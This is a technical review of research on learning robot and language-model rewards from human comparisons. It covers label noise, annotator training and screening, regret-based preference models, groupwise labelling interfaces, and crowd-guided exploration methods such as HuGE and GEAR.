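Among the studies discussed here, Yang and colleagues report the largest disagreement between human labels and the benchmark reward, on two datasets of a robot hand twirling a pen. The labels contradicted the reward 60% of the time on recordings of a human operator, and 55% of the time on a set that adds recordings of an agent imitating the operator. Yang and colleagues call these labels exceptionally noisy and say they limited their agents' performance.

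The labels come from *Preference Transformer*, a 2023 paper by Changyeon Kim and colleagues, not from Yuan and colleagues' crowd. Yuan and colleagues describe that work as using small batches of expert feedback, so the figures are not evidence that non-experts label badly.

Crowd labels that contradict the reward 60% of the time may not be a sign of bad labelling. People who guessed would contradict the reward about half the time, so a rate of 60% suggests that the annotators were consistently judging something else, if there are enough labels to rule out luck. With 100 labels, guessing would produce a rate of 60% or more about three times in 100. With 500, the most this collection contains according to Luu and colleagues, it would practically never happen. The annotators might, for instance, have judged where the pen ended up, while the reward counts how well it was aligned throughout.

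The agents' results are just as ambiguous. Yang and colleagues' agents scored 70 and 89 on the two datasets, and those trained with the rival method DPPO scored 76 and 75. Yuan and colleagues' IQL agents, trained on the benchmark reward itself, scored 78 and 83. If 60% of the labels had been wrong at random, they would have favoured worse behaviour on balance, and agents trained on them should have done badly. Perhaps the contradictions were mainly in pairs with nearly equal returns, where they do little harm. Or perhaps the labels hardly mattered, because Yang and colleagues' method also rewarded the agent for copying the recorded actions on these tasks.

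Asking several people to label each pair would help separate mistakes from the use of a different standard, because careless people disagree with one another as well as with the formula. By that test, people in Metcalf and colleagues' study seem to have judged the standing task by a different standard from the formula's. But several people can share a misunderstanding, so the surest check is to show people the trained agents and ask which one does the task. Metcalf and colleagues didn't do this, so some people might have preferred the agent that scored 0.61 to the one that scored 0.96.

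### Ten labels stretched to thousands

Newer methods need far fewer human labels, so each one matters more. Luu and colleagues start with ten labelled pairs and have a program label thousands more. A network trained on videos of everyday human activities turns each clip into a list of numbers, with similar-looking clips getting similar numbers. The program then matches labelled clips with unlabelled ones by optimal transport, a technique that pairs up two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible.

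Suppose the labelled clips are G (good) and P (poor), and the unlabelled ones are X and Y. Each labelled clip has a weight of 0.5, which is divided between X and Y. G resembles X, so 0.4 of its weight goes to X and 0.1 to Y. P's weight is split the other way. The evidence that X matches G and Y matches P is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the evidence for the opposite match is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The difference of 0.15 favours X as the better clip. Dividing it by the largest possible difference, 0.25, gives a score of 0.6. The program adds up these differences over all the labelled pairs, scales the total in the same way and keeps the new label only if the score passes a threshold.

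Most of the experiments used scripted labels for the initial ten pairs, but Luu and colleagues repeated seven of the experiments with human labels. All the agents in the table learned with IQL. The first three rows show scores on a scale where an expert scores 100, and the last four show success rates in per cent.

| Task | No reward | Benchmark reward | Ten scripted labels | Ten human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
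| Hopper, half expert | 54 | 105 | 106 | 109 |
| Walker2d, half-trained | 19 | 73 | 66 | 59 |
| Walker2d, half expert | 101 | 110 | 108 | 91 |
| Opening a door | 60 | 79 | 84 | 86 |
| Opening a drawer | 61 | 83 | 71 | 70 |
| Sliding a plate | 38 | 56 | 58 | 56 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 47 | 66 | 58 | 57 |

The average score is 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human labels, and the two Walker2d datasets account for the whole difference. On the second, the agent trained on human labels scored lower than one trained with no reward.

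Four people without a robotics background labelled the robot-arm tasks in the last four rows, and there was no noticeable difference between the results with their labels and with computed ones. The only losses were in the first three rows, where the labels come from the *Preference Transformer* collection and Yuan and colleagues attribute them to experts. The tasks differ too much for this to count against experts. It may be easier to see whether a drawer is opening than which of two gaits is better. The program also starts from only ten labels, so a single unusual judgement is 10% of the data, and the program copies it onto many other pairs.

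A method's lead over another with scripted labels may shrink when people do the labelling. On four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot and scripted labels, Yang and colleagues' method averaged a return of 847, compared with 379 for LiRE, a method that arranges clips in a ranked list. On a button-pressing task with human labels, Yang and colleagues' method succeeded 71% of the time and LiRE 70%. The two comparisons also used different robots and recordings, so the labels may not be the cause of the smaller lead. LiRE also did very badly on the human-labelled pen tasks, scoring 4.5 and 14.

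Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested how well a reward model can predict answers it wasn't trained on. After every answer, their method updates its estimate of the reward model and the uncertainty of that estimate, then uses the uncertainty to pick the next question. To keep the updates manageable, it adjusts the network along only 200 directions instead of changing every weight separately.

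The method learned well from 68 simulated labels, although roughly 5 to 15% of such labels were wrong. In one set of tests, its average log-likelihood on new pairs was between −0.22 and −0.29, which means it typically gave the correct answer a probability of 75 to 80%. Guessing would give −0.69, or 50%. When the labels came from crowdworkers, neither this method nor any of the four alternatives predicted the answers well.

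Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the workers. Their method assumes one annotator, and no single reward can fit people who want different things. That is a reasonable guess, but careless answers and pairs of clips that look alike would also lower the score. Identifying the worker behind each answer should improve a model's predictions if the workers wanted different things, but not if they were guessing.

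## Instructions, screening and interfaces that change label quality

Workers who have misunderstood the task can learn to label it better, although workers who want different things will give conflicting labels whatever the researchers do. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, argues that researchers often treat the annotation screen as an implementation detail, although it affects the quality of the feedback and how fast people can give it. Several experiments have kept the task the same and changed the instructions, the selection of workers, the question or the screen.

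### Examples and screening on a driving task

Yuan and colleagues tested their annotation process on the left turn across a junction. Experts annotated 300 clips as a reference, and five groups of crowdworkers each annotated 100 clips under three conditions. In the first condition, the workers saw only a description of the task. The second added five examples annotated by experts, with a detailed analysis of each. In the third, the researchers also mixed in questions that experts had already answered, and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold.

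Each addition significantly raised agreement with the experts, which reached 98% with examples and screening together. Each group had only 100 clips, all from a single driving task, so this means at most a couple of disagreements per group.

Examples can change how people label, but screening can raise average agreement with experts without anyone labelling better. If half the workers agree with the experts on 95% of clips and the other half on 65%, the average is 80%, and dropping the second half raises it to 95%.

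That is a gain if the people who fail are careless, but someone who judges carefully by a different standard fails the same check. If the experts want the car to wait behind a stopped vehicle, a worker who thinks it should pull around will look unreliable. The labels kept after screening therefore reflect the experts' idea of good driving. Yuan and colleagues intended this, and it makes sense when experts know what the agent should do, but it would defeat the purpose of a project meant to find out what ordinary people prefer.

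Check questions about obvious cases, such as a crash, mostly catch inattentive annotators, while questions about close cases also favor annotators whose preferences match the answer key. Short tests are unreliable. If each question has two possible answers and the pass mark is eight out of ten, someone who guesses passes 5% of the time, and someone who is right 80% of the time fails 32% of the time.

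The experiment measured only labels. Agents trained on the crowd's labels later did well on this turn, but that doesn't show how much the examples or the screening contributed.

### What people judge when they compare two clips

Even careful workers can read a question in two ways. They can judge what happens during a clip or what it is likely to lead to. The usual form of the Bradley-Terry model assumes that they add up the reward inside each clip, which researchers call its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. This shortfall is its regret. When actions have predictable effects,

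regret = best total from the start − (partial return + best total from where the clip ends)

The chance that someone prefers clip A to clip B is then 1 / [1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B))].

Suppose a delivery van on a grid loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for reaching a coin and 50 for reaching its destination, six moves away. The best possible total is 44. In clip A, the van drives three moves in the wrong direction and reaches a coin on the third. In clip B, it drives three moves toward the destination.

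| | Clip A (coin) | Clip B (toward the destination) |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Best total from where the clip ends | 50 − 9 = 41 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Regret | 44 − 39 = 5 | 44 − 44 = 0 |
| Chance of being preferred, by partial return | 73% | 27% |
| Chance of being preferred, by regret | 0.7% | 99.3% |

The two models can also make different predictions when the partial returns are equal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 paper, describes two clips that each have a partial return of −2, and one has a regret of 4. If the other has a regret of 0, the partial-return model predicts that people will split evenly, while the regret model predicts that 98% will choose the zero-regret clip.

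The models differ more when tasks involve chance. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it was still a bad decision. For such tasks, Knox and colleagues therefore calculate regret from what an action leads to on average, rather than from what happened in the clip.

The choice of model affects what an agent can learn. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference in total reward between two clips of equal length, so comparisons based on partial return stay the same. But the agent would now gain a point for every step it stayed away from the goal, and would never go there. Comparisons based on regret would change, because different behaviour would now be best. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward that makes the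 right behaviour best, and that comparisons based on partial return sometimes don't.

They also found that regret predicted crowdworkers' answers better in a delivery game of this kind, and that reward functions learned with the regret model tended to produce better policies. But the model assumes people recognize the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely when they have no expertise in the task.

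### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm assumes

Researchers can change the formula to fit people, or change how people answer to fit the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach with crowdworkers and the delivery game. Everyone learned in advance how many points each object and road surface was worth, so the researchers could calculate which clip each model favoured. They tried three ways of influencing the answers:

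- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret. This only tests whether people can be influenced, since a real project doesn't know the reward.
- **Training.** People learned to calculate one of the two quantities, then practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on 12 of them. The researchers' payments imply that this lengthened the study from about 15 minutes to 30.
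- **Wording.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", the screen asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgements by partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgements by regret.

The table shows the share of answers that matched the intended model, first without the influence and then with it.

| Influence | People per group | Toward partial return | Toward regret |
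|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Wording only | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Even without any attempt to influence them, people's answers fitted regret better than partial return in all four experiments, which left less room to shift them toward regret. This suggests that people naturally consider what will happen after a clip ends, as when an annotator rejects a fast robot because it is about to fall.

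Training had a larger effect than wording, but it also changed the wording. When trained people gave their final answers, they were asked directly on screen which path had the higher value of the quantity they had learned. The 22-point gain toward partial return therefore combines the effects of the lessons and this very explicit question.

Training people to use regret didn't carry over to a new game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired from learning two games and a harder calculation. On seven-point scales, these participants found it harder to stay focused than those who had learned partial return (2.4 against 1.2), and felt less able to work out the quantity they had been taught (4.6 against 6.0).

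Changing only the wording is easy, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, asking which path "reflects better decision-making" lowered agreement with the regret model from 66% to 61%, though not significantly. Another question, meant to make people consider both the points in a clip and where it ended, significantly improved the fit to regret by a different measure, but regret was not the model the researchers had intended.

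The small effects in these experiments are less certain than the significance tests indicate. The calculations count each answer as independent, but the 400 or so answers in each wording group came from only nine people, who may each have had their own habits.

Screening also removed many participants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 3.5 out of 6 on a test of the game's rules. Hitting a sheep was the worst possible outcome, so they also excluded anyone who ever preferred a clip that ended that way to one that didn't. This removed 33 of 60 people in the wording experiment, even though everyone had played practice games. In the training experiment, it removed nine of the 19 people in each of the untrained and partial-return groups, but only one of 11 in the regret group. Learning about regret may have helped people understand the game, but because the losses were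 uneven, the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

### Whether the learned rewards improved

The researchers then learned a reward function from each set of answers, calculated the best policy for it, and counted how often that policy came close to the best possible score. Showing people the numbers generally helped with both models, and so did changing the question in the ordinary game. Training people to use regret helped too.

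Training people to use partial return made their answers fit the model much better, but the resulting policies were comparatively poor, probably because too few of the randomly generated clips showed the van reaching its destination early. Comparing two clips of equal length can't show whether every step's reward is too high or too low, but a comparison with a clip that ends early can, because that clip has fewer steps. The policies improved when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 computed comparisons that included such clips, so training people to answer well is not enough if the clips they compare are uninformative.

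An algorithm that assumed people judge by partial return also learned well from people trained to use regret, even though their answers didn't fit that assumption. This is possibly because it learned to score each action by how far it falls short of the best one. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring action will then behave well, even though the score isn't the original reward.

Labels and policies didn't always improve together. Training people to use regret in one game improved the policies learned from their answers in a new game, even though those answers didn't fit regret any better. Each group had ten people, so some of that improvement could be chance.

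### Shaping answers and shaping preferences

Such training may change what people want as well as how they answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim only to change how people turn their values into answers. The two were easy to separate in their game because the researchers assigned the values, including what a coin was worth. In a real project, annotators have to decide for themselves what matters, and teaching them to ignore where a clip is heading could make them care less about consequences.

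The researchers had told participants that the better path was always the one with the higher value of the quantity they were trained to use. When asked how often they agreed, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), people trained to use regret averaged 6.3, but those trained to use partial return averaged only 4.2. Many in the partial-return group were evidently choosing paths that they didn't consider better.

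If instructions tell annotators to judge behaviour by the points scored so far, this does no harm as long as the algorithm treats their answers as reports of the score. It becomes a problem if another team later reuses the dataset as a record of which behaviour people like. Instructions are part of what a label means, so a dataset should include them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did check a different objection, that their training only taught people the rules of the game better. If so, one group's answers should have fitted both models best, but no group's did. To test whether training changes people's values, researchers would need a task on which people already have views. They could ask people to judge complete runs before and after the training, without mentioning any rule.

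### Clip length

Which model people follow matters less when clips are longer. If two clips start from the same situation and run to the end of a task without chance events, partial return and regret always rank them the same way, because nothing remains to be gained or lost after they end. In the van example, if both clips continued to the destination by the best route, their totals would be 39 and 44, so clip B would rank higher under either model.

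One-step clips contain no later rewards. Knox and colleagues prove that when people compare such clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip, their choices can't reveal how much they value later rewards relative to immediate ones. This weighting can determine whether an agent should accept a small loss now for a larger gain later.

Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons of longer clips taught the agent more per clip but less per frame. Making clips very short saved little time, because people still had to work out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers chose the shortest clips in that range, which lasted one to two seconds in the robot tasks. The best length therefore depends on how quickly people can understand the scene and how soon an action's consequences appear.

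### "Equal" and "can't tell"

The answers "equal" and "can't tell" should have different effects on training. "Equal" means the person sees no difference in quality. "Can't tell" may only mean that the camera angle hid the robot's feet, and treating the clips as equal would then teach the reward model something false.

Metcalf and colleagues think that ties gave the agents trained on their crowd's labels an early lead, but they didn't test this separately.

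Clear instructions can reduce how often people answer "can't tell". In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training experiment, untrained people gave this answer for 27 of 500 pairs. People trained to use regret gave it for nine, and people trained to use partial return gave it for three. Changing only the question made less difference. The neutral question got 16 such answers out of 450, and the other two got 13 and eight. Fewer "can't tell" answers mean more labels from the same work, but these counts don't show whether the additional labels were accurate. Every group could choose "can't tell", so the experiment also doesn't show whether offering that option improves the labels or the agent.

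Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded these answers. This can leave a reward model with too few subtle differences to learn from, as can keeping only the pairs that people agree on.

### Comparing groups of clips

Letting people compare many clips at once is another way to get more from each answer. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a program sorts clips by how similar the robot's movements are, allowing for differences in timing, and displays them as a ring. Small inner segments represent single clips, and larger outer segments represent groups of similar ones. Clicking two segments opens both groups as videos, side by side. The annotator can remove a clip that doesn't belong or move it to the other group, then choose the better group.

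Coloured lines across the ring show which clips the annotator has compared. Grey lines show suggested comparisons. The program prioritises groups of similar size where its reward models' predictions differ on how the groups compare but agree on the clips within each group.

The program turns each answer into ordinary comparisons. If one group has six clips and the other has four, it creates six pairs, so that every clip appears at least once. When the researchers instead used every possible pair (24 in this example), agents often got stuck in mediocre behaviour. Shi describes a related problem with InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human rankings, where a single ranking produced many overlapping comparisons. Its developers processed all the comparisons from one ranking together to reduce overfitting.

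Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning tried both interfaces on Hopper, the one-legged robot. After half an hour of practice, they gave feedback for 21 minutes with each interface. Half of them used the interfaces in the opposite order.

| | Ordinary comparisons | Group comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in the same time | Baseline | 87% more |
| Labels that contradicted the benchmark reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
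| Average return of the trained agent | 648 | 1,043 |

Nine of the ten participants produced more labels when judging groups of clips, but these labels aren't independent, because one wrong judgement about a group can produce several wrong labels. If they were independent, the larger number of labels and the lower error rate would together provide about twice as much information in the same time, so the real gain is probably smaller. The error rate may also be lower because the questions were easier. Participants chose about a third of the comparisons themselves, and two groups that clearly differ are easier to judge than two similar clips.

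Group comparisons produced the better agent in seven of the ten sessions. If the two interfaces were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in three. The researchers do not claim a significant difference. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that group comparisons increase the number of labels than that they improve the agent's performance.

Simulations on six tasks suggest that the choice of groups matters more than the number of labels. With 400 questions, simulated annotators who explored and chose their own groups trained agents that scored 69% higher on average than those trained on ordinary comparisons. But their answers produced about 690 labels, compared with 400 from ordinary comparisons. When every method had the same number of labels, the advantage shrank and was no longer significant (p = 0.08), and letting the program choose the groups was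 significantly worse than ordinary comparisons.

The simulated explorers also had the unrealistic advantage of knowing the true return of every clip, which they used to spread their comparisons evenly from the worst behaviour to the best. People have to find such a spread by watching videos. If they compare only robots that stand with robots that have fallen, the agent may learn to stand still, because nothing in the labels shows that crawling forward is better than lying on the ground.

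Participants rated the interface as more efficient and more useful than ordinary comparisons, but even the participant who got the best result with it found it more mentally demanding. The researchers recommend it for focused, well-trained users and no more than about 200 clips per round. Crowdworkers without that training might compare large groups too hastily, and each hasty answer would add several bad labels.

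## Non-expert comparisons that guide exploration instead of defining the reward

Clear instructions, screening and methods that filter or reverse bad labels all try to make the reward model more accurate. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells et al., 2023) instead limits the damage a wrong answer can do. A reward function both defines the best behaviour and guides the agent towards it by rewarding progress. The paper's method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), asks people which of two states is closer to the goal and uses their answers only for guidance. The agent gets its goal separately, as a state it has to reach, such as a kitchen with three particular doors open. Wrong answers make the agent explore in the wrong place for a while, but they don't change the definition of success.

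A reward model trained on the same answers has no such protection. An agent that maximizes it "would take the reward function too seriously", Torne said in *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department.

### Returning to a promising state and exploring from there

An agent that acts at random will almost never open three doors in a row. Rewarding it for reaching new states helps, but it then explores everything, including places that have nothing to do with the task. HuGE uses people's answers to narrow the search:

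1. The program picks a state that the agent has already visited, favouring those that seem close to the goal.
2. The agent starts from its usual position and uses its current policy to head for that state. It stops when it arrives, runs out of time or gets stuck.
3. From there, it takes random actions for a fixed number of steps, which may lead somewhere new.
4. The policy trains on recordings of these attempts.
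5. From time to time, people see pairs of visited states and say which is closer to the goal. A network learns distances from their answers through the Bradley-Terry model, with the smaller distance going to the state that people choose.

Step 4 relies on hindsight relabelling, which treats each action as an example of how to reach the states that came later in the same recording. If the robot tries to open the microwave but opens the sliding cabinet instead, the recording still shows which movements open the cabinet. The policy takes the desired state as an input, so one network learns to reach all the states the agent has visited, including the real goal once exploration has reached it.

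This training uses no human answers, and Torne and colleagues call the resulting policies unbiased and optimal. "Optimal" is a little strong, because a recording shows one way to reach a state, which may be a detour, and people's answers influence which recordings exist. Mistaken answers can therefore still affect the route a policy learns, but not the goal it is trained to reach.

### How much to trust the answers

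Write d(s) for the estimated distance from state s to the goal. The chance that the program picks s in step 1 is

exp(−α × d(s)) / [sum of exp(−α × d(s′)) over all visited states s′]

The setting α determines how far the program trusts people. (The paper calls it a temperature, although a higher temperature usually means a more random choice, and here a higher α means a less random one.) With three visited states, the chances are:

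| State | Estimated distance | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 33% | 67% | 99.3% |
| B | 2 | 33% | 24% | 0.7% |
| C | 3 | 33% | 9% | 0.005% |

At α = 0, the program ignores people's comparisons and picks at random, while at α = 5 it nearly always picks A. If people are wrong and C is the best place to explore from, the program still picks C about once in 11 rounds at α = 1, but only about once in 22,000 at α = 5.

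### Against a learned reward

Torne and colleagues first tested HuGE on six simulated tasks, using a hand-written distance formula to answer the comparisons. The rival methods included one that learned a reward from comparisons, as in Christiano and colleagues' system, and one that trained directly on the distance formula. The table shows each agent's final distance from the goal, averaged over four runs. Lower is better, and the units differ between tasks.

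| Task | HuGE | Reward learned from comparisons | Distance formula as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms (a small map) | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Large maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck around walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen, three doors | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

HuGE beat the learned reward on every task, but errors in the reward model explain only part of this. On the last four tasks, the exact formula did about as badly as the reward learned from comparisons. The problem there must be the formula itself or PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm that the other two methods used and HuGE didn't. The two navigation tasks are better evidence against using answers as a reward, because the exact formula worked there and the learned reward failed.

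### 109 annotators and a simulated kitchen

In the crowdsourced experiment, 109 people in 13 countries judged pictures of a simulated robot arm that had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. They watched a video of a successful attempt, then saw up to 30 pairs of pictures and clicked the one closer to the finished task, or "I don't know". Thirty answers took less than two minutes. The program requested 20 answers after every 50 attempts and continued training without them if nobody responded within 30 seconds.

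The agent trained on the crowd's 2,678 answers did better than one trained on computed answers and one trained on 1,670 answers from four people. Torne and colleagues take this as a sign that a wider variety of annotators does no harm. That is fair, but the result doesn't show that variety helps, because the crowd also gave 60% more answers. They report no agent that used the crowd's answers as a reward, so the evidence for separating exploration from reward comes from computed answers, even though human error was the reason for separating them.

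These annotators weren't typical crowdworkers either. They were unpaid acquaintances of the researchers' collaborators, and 39% had a graduate or professional degree.

According to the paper's appendix, a single annotator labelled each of the two real-robot tasks, although MIT EECS describes the 109 people as having trained the real robots too. In one task, a LoCoBot (a small mobile robot with an arm) used about 130 answers to learn to pick up objects and put them in place. The paper gives the training time as 20 hours in one passage and about 30 in another. In the other task, the robot learned to draw the letter U in six hours from 150 answers.

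Both robots learned from camera images, started from five imperfect demonstrations and improved as they trained. The demonstrations also supplied comparisons, because the program treated later moments in a demonstration as closer to the goal. A drawing attempt lasted 12 steps, so one demonstration could yield 78 comparisons and five could yield 390, well over twice as many as the annotator gave. No robot had only the demonstrations, so it's hard to say how much the human answers added.

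### Random errors and persistent ones

Torne and colleagues simulated wrong answers in Four Rooms by adding random error to the distances that the simulated annotator compared. The agent took longer to learn as the error grew, but still reached the goal. In one test the error was 1 unit, on a map where neighbouring rooms are about 0.5 apart and the start is 1.6 from the goal. If 1 unit is the standard deviation of an independent error in each distance, the annotator would misjudge two states a room apart about 36% of the time, and two states at opposite ends of the route about 13%.

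With this much error, the learned distances had three low points, only one of them at the goal. An agent rewarded for reducing its estimated distance could settle at either of the other two. HuGE sends the agent to all three and learns a route to each, so it wastes effort on two of them but still finds the goal. This explanation is persuasive, but the researchers support it with a map of the learned distances, not with an agent trained to minimize them.

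In Four Rooms, the agent still learned, but more slowly, when the annotator stopped answering as soon as the agent entered the second room, or answered only when two states were about a room apart. Five answers per session worked about as well as 20 or 100, but a single answer worked much worse. Learning distances cut the number of answers needed by 40% to 59%, depending on how often the program asked, compared with sending the agent to whichever state the annotator had picked. Some runs without learned distances also failed when questions were infrequent.

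None of these tests covers people who are consistently wrong, for example because the camera angle makes a closed microwave look open. Suppose 1,000 visited states have an estimated distance of 1, and the only state from which the agent could make progress has an estimated distance of 3. At α = 1, the program would pick the useful state about once in 7,400 rounds. If it ignored people and picked at random, it would pick that state once in 1,001. Misleading answers can therefore be much worse than none. At one minute per attempt, 7,400 attempts would take a real robot five days, and the random actions that follow might still make no progress. The agent may reach the goal eventually, as Torne and colleagues say, but it could take too long to be practical.

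### Robots that learn without resets

A simulator can close the kitchen doors before each attempt, but with a real robot, somebody usually has to do that by hand. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) adapts HuGE to avoid these manual resets. In the resulting system, GEAR, the robot alternates between trying to reach the target and trying to return to the start, so each success sets up the next attempt.

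A state that people consider close to the goal may be out of reach from where the robot is now. GEAR therefore looks for states that are often paired with the current one in its recordings, which suggests that the policy can reach them. It then chooses among them by estimated distance to the goal. If none qualifies, the robot acts at random. In simulations without resets, GEAR did better than HuGE, which often sent the agent toward states it couldn't reach.

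GEAR also trained physical robots using comparisons from crowdworkers. The workers saw two states and a goal, and didn't need to know how the robot moves. A TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, learned to cross a furnished room from 453 comparisons by 40 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers over eight hours. A robot arm learned to push a bowl across a table from 200 comparisons by 22 workers in one hour. Both robots started with about ten demonstrations, and someone had to nudge the bowl out of a corner roughly every half hour.

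The workers received $0.50 for 12 questions, about two minutes' work. Four of the questions had known answers, and Balsells and colleagues rejected anyone who did worse than one wrong answer and one "I don't know". This test was lenient, since someone who guessed on all four would make at most one mistake 31% of the time.

### What one non-expert can show

Balsells and colleagues also compared four sources of human feedback in a simulation of Four Rooms:

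| Source | People | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Screened Mechanical Turk workers | 66 | 445 |
| Recruits from a university mailing list, mostly experts in computer science or robotics | 29 | 752 |
| One acquaintance with no knowledge of the field | 1 | 327 |
| One expert who knew the project well | 1 | 341 |

The researchers conclude that GEAR can learn from non-experts without any loss of performance. Their result with a single non-expert shows that this is possible, but not how often it would happen. If a third of non-experts gave answers too poor to train the agent, one picked at random would still have a two-in-three chance of succeeding, and this one was an acquaintance of the researchers rather than a random pick. The comparison between the 66 workers and the 29 experts is more informative, although the experts gave 69% more answers and the researchers had screened the workers.

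Expertise also makes little difference in this task, because anyone who can read a floor plan can judge which of two points is closer to a room. A fairer test would use a task in which novices misjudge progress, such as assembling a device where a part that looks finished blocks the next step.

### Tasks without a goal state

Separating exploration from reward works only if someone can specify the goal as a state that the agent can recognize. Many of the tasks that led researchers to use human feedback have no such goal. A single frame can't show that a robot walks well, and a backflip starts and ends with the robot standing, so the final state doesn't show whether it flipped. In these tasks, people's feedback has to define success.

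Defining success by a final state also ignores how the robot gets there, so a robot that knocks over a lamp while crossing a room still succeeds. Balsells and colleagues list safety among their method's limitations, since random exploration with a real robot can do damage. Random exploration also made drawing difficult. Any stray mark stayed on the board for the rest of the attempt, so Torne and colleagues had to keep the exploration short.

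### Later work

Later methods still choose intermediate states, but often with programs instead of people. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) uses a large pretrained model to choose which saved state to return to. *DISCOVER* (2025) selects intermediate goals automatically, and several leading exploration methods that don't select goals failed even in the paper's simpler environments.

*GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) compares two uses of the same error-prone answers, which HuGE's crowd experiment did not do. A model that accepts images and text compares pictures of states and decides which is closer to a written goal, such as an open drawer. Each state has a rating, like a chess player's, that rises or falls with every comparison, so later answers can correct a mistake. Across seven simulated tasks, GoalLadder's agents succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with about 45% for a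 method that trained a reward model on answers from the same image-and-text model, at the same rate of questions.

Unlike HuGE, GoalLadder makes the top-rated state the agent's target and rewards the agent for getting closer to it, so a lasting mistake in the ratings would change what the agent learns to do. Its advantage comes from repeatedly comparing a few promising states, not from keeping the comparison results out of the reward. It also requires tasks where a single image can show progress.

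*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons both to train a reward model and to guide exploration, by giving the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states like those in preferred clips. When a computer supplied error-free answers, the better of the system's two versions succeeded 97% of the time on six simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 70% for the best rival. But in a test of how the system chooses its questions, success fell sharply when the researchers made 10% of the answers wrong. Using comparisons to guide exploration evidently doesn't protect an agent from wrong answers if the same answers also define its reward. This result isn't directly comparable with the Four Rooms test, where errors occurred mainly in comparisons between similar states.

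People can also guide exploration with hints about actions. In *CueLearner*, by Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), an annotator corrects the agent with hints such as "more to the left". A network learns from these hints and adjusts the agent's actions in every second episode, while the policy trains on the task's own reward for reaching the goal. In simulation, a four-legged robot learned to navigate with 350 to 500 hints. To do as well, it needed almost ten times as many good-or-bad scores, but only 50 to 100 demonstrations. A program gave the feedback in these comparisons, and the researchers used human hints only in a final test with a real robot.

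*CrowdMAPS* (Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026) let non-experts teach the policy directly. An expert first recorded a real robot arm doing tasks such as pouring and sorting. Then 47 people, most of whom had never used a robot arm, looked at moments from the recordings and posed a virtual arm to show other good next moves, typically in 7 to 12 seconds. Raising the number of moves per moment from one to ten increased the average success rate from 38.7% to 74.2%, without more recording on the robot.

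The policy imitates these moves, so a bad one would teach it a bad movement. A researcher therefore checked every submission and accepted between 51% and 98% of them, depending on the task. This checking takes up some of the expert time that crowdsourcing is supposed to save.

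## Feedback formats in language model training

Developers train language models on human judgements much as they train robots. The model is the policy, a user's prompt is the situation, and people judge written answers instead of clips. There is no benchmark reward for a good answer, so researchers usually test the trained model by collecting more judgements, either from people or from another language model that imitates human judges. The feedback format can therefore affect the test as well as the training.

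### Ratings and choices that disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) was among the first studies to compare feedback formats systematically on text. The researchers had Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot of the time, answer a wide range of instructions, and recruited 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk at $18 an hour. Thirteen workers rated 1,000 answers one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7. The other 13 saw the same answers as 500 pairs and chose the better one or called them equal. Four people judged each item, and the researchers pooled the judgements of three.

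The ratings of two responses imply a choice between them, which matched the direct choice in 40.6% of pairs. Bansal and colleagues call the other 59.4% inconsistent. In most of these, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs. When both produced a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time.

Different people used each format, so some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. One worker's choices agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called the pair equal. Scored the same way, ratings and choices agreed 63% of the time. A panel of three is steadier than a single worker, so two panels using the same format should have agreed more than 63% of the time. The format therefore probably had some effect, though the effect was much smaller than the 59.4% suggests.

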